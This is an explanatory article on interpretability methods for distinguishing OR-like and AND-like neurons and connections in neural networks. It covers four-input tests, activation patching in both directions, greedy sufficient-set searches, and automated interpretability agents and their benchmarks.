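The percentages of polysemantic neurons are the closest thing to a count of OR-like neurons, but they include any neuron with unrelated triggers, regardless of how it responds when two are present. They also leave out neurons with related alternatives, such as the dog-head unit. An output neuron like the one for "grocery store" responds to very different scenes, but that does not make it a strict OR. The OR relations that researchers have reported in GPT-2 small are between the model's components and do not show how a single neuron responds.

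A clearer case comes from a small network that learned a logical formula. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes this network and uses its weights to explain how it computes the formula. Each part of the first layer detects that a particular pair of inputs is absent, and a second-layer neuron receives these signals through negative weights. Any one signal, if large enough, makes the neuron's sum negative. A ReLU applied to such a sum would output 0 whether one signal or several were present, which is a strict OR with its output reversed. However, the weights only approximate the ideal formula, and the task the network learned was itself logical.

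This suggests that a search for strict ORs in ReLU networks should include neurons that any one of several features can silence. Once one feature has brought a ReLU's output to zero, other inhibiting features can't lower it further, whereas exciting features usually add up. Graded ORs are probably more common than strict ones among excited neurons, because they need only two positive weights and a bias that isn't too negative. A strict OR would need inhibition of the right strength, a gate that offsets the second feature, or saturation somewhere in the network. If graded ORs are more common, blank saliency maps will be a less frequent problem than top examples and optimised images that show both features together.

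## Which experiments can tell an OR from an AND?

A researcher can find out whether a neuron computes OR or AND by showing the network four images: one with neither a wheel nor a window, one with only a wheel, one with only a window, and one with both. If each feature is either fully present or absent, and nothing else in the image changes, the four activations completely describe the neuron's response to these two features.

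The test compares the neuron's activation on each single-feature image with its activations on the images with neither feature and with both. For a strict OR, one feature alone raises the activation from the "neither" value to the "both" value. For the graded OR, ReLU(x1 + x2), one feature raises it halfway, and for AND, one feature leaves it unchanged. XOR and "a wheel and no window" output 0 when neither or both features are present, but fire for at least one of the single-feature images.

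One set of four images may not be enough, because the neuron also receives signals from the rest of the picture. Suppose an AND neuron, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), gets an extra 0.5 from a road in the background. It then computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5) and fires for a wheel alone. With an extra 1, it computes the graded OR. A researcher therefore has to repeat the test on several backgrounds and may find that the same neuron behaves like an AND on some of them and like an OR on others.

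The test works for text too. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes an imaginary neuron in a language model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" and needs both words to do so. The paper suggests replacing only "Nobel" or only "Peace" with a random word. These two versions, the original text and a version with both words replaced are the four inputs.

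### Removing features and adding them

With many candidate features, researchers usually change one at a time. They can start from an input that has all the features and remove each in turn, or start from an input that has none and add each in turn. For two features, the results are:

| Function | Remove one from an input with both | Add one to an input with neither |
|---|---|---|
| Strict OR | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
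| AND | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Graded OR | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

Removing one feature at a time from an input that contains both identifies both features of an AND but neither feature of a strict OR. Adding one at a time to an input that contains neither has the opposite result. Both methods identify the features of a graded OR.

With only two features, removing and adding features produce the same single-feature images. Removing the wheel from an image with both features gives the same window-only image as adding a window to an image with neither. The results differ because the researcher compares that image with a different starting image in each test. With ten features, the two kinds of test use different inputs, since each removal leaves nine features and each addition shows one. Testing n features both ways takes 2n tests, or 20 for ten features, plus the two starting inputs.

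The same asymmetry appears when researchers intervene inside a network. In activation patching, they run a model on an original text, such as "The Colosseum is in", and a slightly altered one, such as "The Louvre is in". They copy one component's activation from one run into the other and see whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris or back. Heimersheim and Nanda use the term noising for copying from the altered run into the original, which removes a piece of information and shows which activations the model needs to keep its answer. Denoising copies from the original run into the altered one and shows which activations are enough to restore the answer.

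Heimersheim and Nanda work through both cases with three hypothetical components and recommend noising for AND and denoising for OR. Mueller agrees that researchers should use both noising and denoising, and extends the advice to cases without a matched pair of texts, where a researcher can switch off a component when it is active and inject a high activation when it is not.

The backup components described earlier are often the closest thing to an OR in a language model. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. In that case, removing the main component reveals only about 30% of its contribution, which is usually still enough to notice.

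### When no single change matters

For some neurons, neither removing nor adding a single feature reveals what they respond to. One example is a neuron that fires for (A and B) or (C and D), where A and B might be a wheel and a window, and C and D a sail and a mast. When all four are present, removing any one leaves the other pair intact, so the neuron keeps firing. When none are present, adding any one is not enough to make it fire. Because all eight tests show no change, a researcher might conclude that the neuron ignores all four features.

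A greedy search does better because it doesn't put a feature back unless the neuron needs it:

1. Remove A. The neuron still fires because of C and D, so A stays out.
2. Remove B as well. The neuron still fires.
3. Remove C. The neuron stops, so C goes back in. The same happens with D.
4. C and D are therefore a sufficient pair. Block them by keeping both absent, and restore A and B.
5. The neuron fires again, and removing either A or B stops it, so A and B are another sufficient pair.
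6. With both pairs blocked, the neuron is silent and the search ends.

*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) presents a general method of this kind for explaining a model's decisions. At each step, the method masks the feature whose removal lowers the output least. It continues until it has masked every feature, even if the output falls below a chosen threshold earlier, because the output may recover as more features are masked. It then restores features, starting with the last one masked, until the output reaches the threshold. The restored features form a sufficient set, and the method starts again with those features masked.

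Carter and colleagues show that the method separates generalised versions of OR and AND. In their setup, each of several groups of features has a score that passes the threshold only if the whole group is present. If the output is the maximum of the scores (a kind of OR), the method returns each group as a separate set. If the output is the minimum (a kind of AND), it returns a single set that contains all the groups.

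For a graded OR such as ReLU(x1 + x2), the result depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 1, the method finds two sufficient sets, the wheel alone and the window alone. With a threshold of 1.5, it finds one set containing both, as it would for an AND.

The greedy search also assumes that the sets do not overlap. Suppose a neuron fires when any two of three features are present. Single removals and single additions again change nothing. The search finds one pair, blocks it, and stops because the remaining feature is not enough alone, so it misses the other two pairs. In the example with four features, a neuron that fires for any two of the four would give the same result at every step above. Only tests of the mixed pairs, such as A with C, would distinguish it from the original neuron, and the search never tries them.

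Without further assumptions, identifying the function a neuron computes from n binary features requires testing all 2ⁿ inputs, which is 16 for four features and more than a million for twenty.

Components that cancel each other cause a different problem. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) includes a small network of XOR gates in which one component is essential and the other four cancel in pairs. Removing one member of a pair can change the output, but removing both does not. A search that restores every component whose removal changes the output can therefore keep components the network doesn't need.

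Greedy search is also slow on photographs. The number of runs Carter and colleagues need for each set grows with the square of the number of features, so treating each pixel of a 224-by-224 image as a feature would take more than a billion runs. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) describes a faster version that ranks pixels by gradient and masks many at once. Its sets are always sufficient but may be larger than necessary. For a strict OR, this shortcut could again make the neuron look like an AND. Both features have a zero gradient at the start, so the program might mask them in the same batch and later restore them together.

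*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applied the blocking step to four trained language models. It identified the connections that the models use to process whether something is alive, removed them, and repeated the search, which found almost no working substitute in any of the models. This is evidence against a second small set of connections that would be sufficient alone, but the paper notes that the search could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

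### Sorting the connections of a language model

Chen and colleagues use the two directions to classify connections in which a "receiver" component gets signals from several "senders". The senders form an AND gate if the receiver needs all of them, an OR gate if any one is enough, and an ADDER gate if each contributes its own amount, as in the graded OR.

The proof follows the table above. Replacing a sender's activation with its value from the altered text removes the sender, and restoring its original activation in the altered run adds it back. Removal therefore finds every sender of an AND gate, addition finds every sender of an OR gate, and either one finds every sender of an ADDER gate.

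The gradient-based search that missed every OR connection was run in the removal direction, and it finds them all when run in the addition direction. In Chen and colleagues' toy model, the OR receiver computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where x is the sum of the two senders' outputs, and its derivative is 1 when both senders are inactive. The AND receiver computes ReLU(x − 1), whose derivative at that point is 0, so only the removal direction works for AND.

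Chen and colleagues therefore run each search twice. They label a connection AND if only removal finds it, OR if only addition finds it, and ADDER if both do. None of these labels describes inhibition. The same rule would label the inputs to an XOR as ADDER connections, because changing either input alone always alters the output. For "a wheel and no window", it would label the wheel OR and the window AND. The activations for all four combinations of the two inputs would identify either function.

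They tested the labels on GPT-2 small, with texts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They randomly removed one or two connections into the same receiver, 30 times per receiver, and measured how far the model's predicted probabilities moved:

- For AND connections, removing two had about the same effect as removing one.
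- For OR connections, removing one had little effect.
- For ADDER connections, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one.

These results all match the definitions, but they are weaker support than they appear. If a receiver had only two senders, the single removals and additions would already cover all four inputs, and the results would follow from the labels. Many receivers in GPT-2 small have more than two senders, so the experiment is still a partial test.

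The functions of the connected components are more independent evidence, because earlier researchers had worked out what many of them do in this task. AND gates mostly combined components with different functions, while the senders of an OR gate nearly always had the same function, as one would expect of backups.

Using both directions also made the results more stable. Chen and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds and compared the sets of connections it found. With 1,000 connections and one of the three search methods, the sets from removal alone differed by about 90 more connections than the sets from both directions did. This fits the idea that a removal search keeps one of several interchangeable OR connections more or less at random.

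Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is mainly theoretical. The connections they found using both addition and removal reproduced the model's output about as well as those found by removal alone. Their analysis assumes that the receiver is connected directly to the output, because further gates in between would make each gate's effect hard to isolate. The labels depend on how many connections each search keeps. If the addition search keeps too few, ADDER connections look like AND, and if it keeps too many, they look like OR. Chen and colleagues assume that it is best for both searches to keep the same number.

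The share of each gate type also varied with the search method, so the experiment cannot show how common ORs are, even among the attention heads and whole layers it covers.

Removing several features at once gives more information, but the results are easy to misread. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) examines Geneformer, a model trained on the gene activity of single cells. The effect of removing two features from the same biological pathway together was 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects. For three features, it was 0.59 times the sum. The paper interprets this as redundancy and as a sign that the model does not require several of these features together.

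For a single neuron, however, a joint effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects fits an AND better than a strict OR. With a strict OR, as shown earlier, removing both features has a larger effect than the separate removals combined. With an AND, removing either feature or both lowers the activation by 1, so the joint effect is half the sum. The Geneformer figures combine effects on many parts of the model, so they don't establish an AND either. Adding the features one at a time would help to decide between the two.

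### Reading the weights

A neuron's weights can sometimes answer the question without any new images. Suppose the wheel detector in the layer below outputs a1 when there is a wheel, and the window detector outputs a2 when there is a window. A ReLU neuron with weights w1 and w2 and bias b fires for a wheel alone if

w1a1 + b > 0

and for a window alone if w2a2 + b > 0. If both conditions hold, either feature is enough. If neither holds but w1a1 + w2a2 + b is positive, the neuron needs both.

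Telling an OR from an AND is difficult because a1 and a2 vary between images. Suppose both weights are 1 and the bias is −1. A small wheel that gives a1 = 0.6 cannot activate the neuron without a window, but a large one that gives a1 = 1.5 produces an activation of 0.5 by itself. A neuron may also have hundreds of inputs from other neurons, which add to the bias as the road did earlier.

So we can make a prediction from the weights and test it with the four images. The prediction also depends on whether the detectors in the layer below really respond to wheels and windows.

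### Making a feature absent

The cleanest way to control a feature is to draw the input. A 2020 study of curve detectors in InceptionV1 used artificial curves to vary properties such as orientation separately. A program could likewise draw a car with or without its wheels and windows and keep everything else fixed. However, the neuron may respond differently to a drawing than to a photograph.

Photographs are harder to control. Covering a wheel with a black disc leaves something round in the same place, which a wheel detector may still recognise. An AND neuron would then keep firing and look like an OR. If an edit damages the rest of the picture, an OR neuron may stop firing because the image has become too strange, and so look like an AND.

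Image-editing programs help but are not reliable. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, describe MAIA, a system that generates and edits images to test neurons. Its editing tool sometimes failed to follow instructions, so they instructed MAIA to replace objects, such as a bow tie with a plain shirt, rather than just remove them.

Inside a network, "absent" can mean an activation of zero, the average activation, or the activation from another input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) prefers the last, citing the argument that zeros and averages can take a model too far from activations that actually occur. In Mueller's example, the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, and their average is the centre, which no input produces.

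When an experiment replaces activations with those from another input, the choice of input matters, because a feature can look irrelevant if both inputs share it. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between these texts finds components that track which person the text mentions, but misses components that recognise a political leader, because both texts mention one.

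### Automated experiments

The four-input test also requires someone to think of testing wheels and windows. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this matters with a benchmark of more than 2,000 known functions. Sixty of them respond to words from either of two subjects, such as "time and duration" or "winter sports". A language model chooses inputs, observes the outputs and describes the function. The best agent, which used GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of all the functions adequately.

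For functions that detect one or two subjects, the agent's success rate rose from 0.56 to 0.89 when it began with ten example words, two of which were relevant. GPT-4 also scored 0.89 with only the examples and no experiments, so for these functions good starting candidates mattered more than the ability to experiment. The inputs were single words, which rarely belong to two subjects, so an agent could learn that either subject was sufficient but usually not what happens when both are present.

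MAIA's developers made a similar benchmark for images, with 85 artificial neurons. Some detect one concept, some detect either of two, such as "window OR wheel", and some detect a concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. When both concepts are present, an OR neuron returns the average of their confidence scores. If the scores are 0.9 for the wheel and 0.5 for the window, the activation is 0.7, which is lower than for the wheel alone.

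Human judges chose which of two descriptions of an artificial neuron better matched the correct label. They preferred MAIA's description to a human expert's in 53% of comparisons, and to MILAN's in 73%. MILAN works only from example images. These figures cover all three types of neuron, so they don't show how often MAIA recognised an OR.

Rott Shaham and colleagues also instructed MAIA to update its hypotheses only if the new activations were higher than before, which could hide a graded OR. If an image with both features produces an activation of 2 and a later image with only a wheel produces 1, the agent would disregard the second result, which rules out AND. They report a related failure in which MAIA created one underwater image with an unusually high activation and settled on an overly specific description without testing alternatives.

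More recent systems include comparisons in their procedure. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that writes 12 texts that should activate a feature and 12 matched texts that should not. If the feature is a graded OR, this test exposes "wheel and window" as a wrong description only if some texts in the second group mention just a wheel or just a window.

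The agent then revises its description up to four times. A revision ranked above the original for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model. This is weak evidence of improvement, because with four revisions and one original, a random ranking would put a revision above the original 80% of the time. The agent also reports when several different descriptions fit a feature about equally well but, as with *NeuronScope*, the list of descriptions doesn't show how they combine.

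Letting an agent design its own experiments does not guarantee better explanations. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, to explain components in six circuits that researchers had already studied. It averaged about 14 tool calls per component but did no better overall than the same model given a fixed set of results in one pass. The model also appeared to remember at least one of the published analyses. Benchmarks of newly constructed functions avoid that problem, and they can include ORs and ANDs whose correct answers nobody disputes. Newer models may design better experiments than the models in these tests did.

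The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) varies sentence templates and the surrounding context to find the conditions that activate a feature, which is close to what the four-input test requires. The test can be practical to run on text. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), an agent looking for the feature behind a given concept can submit up to 64 texts of its own in one request and get the activations back, which is enough for 16 complete four-input tests.
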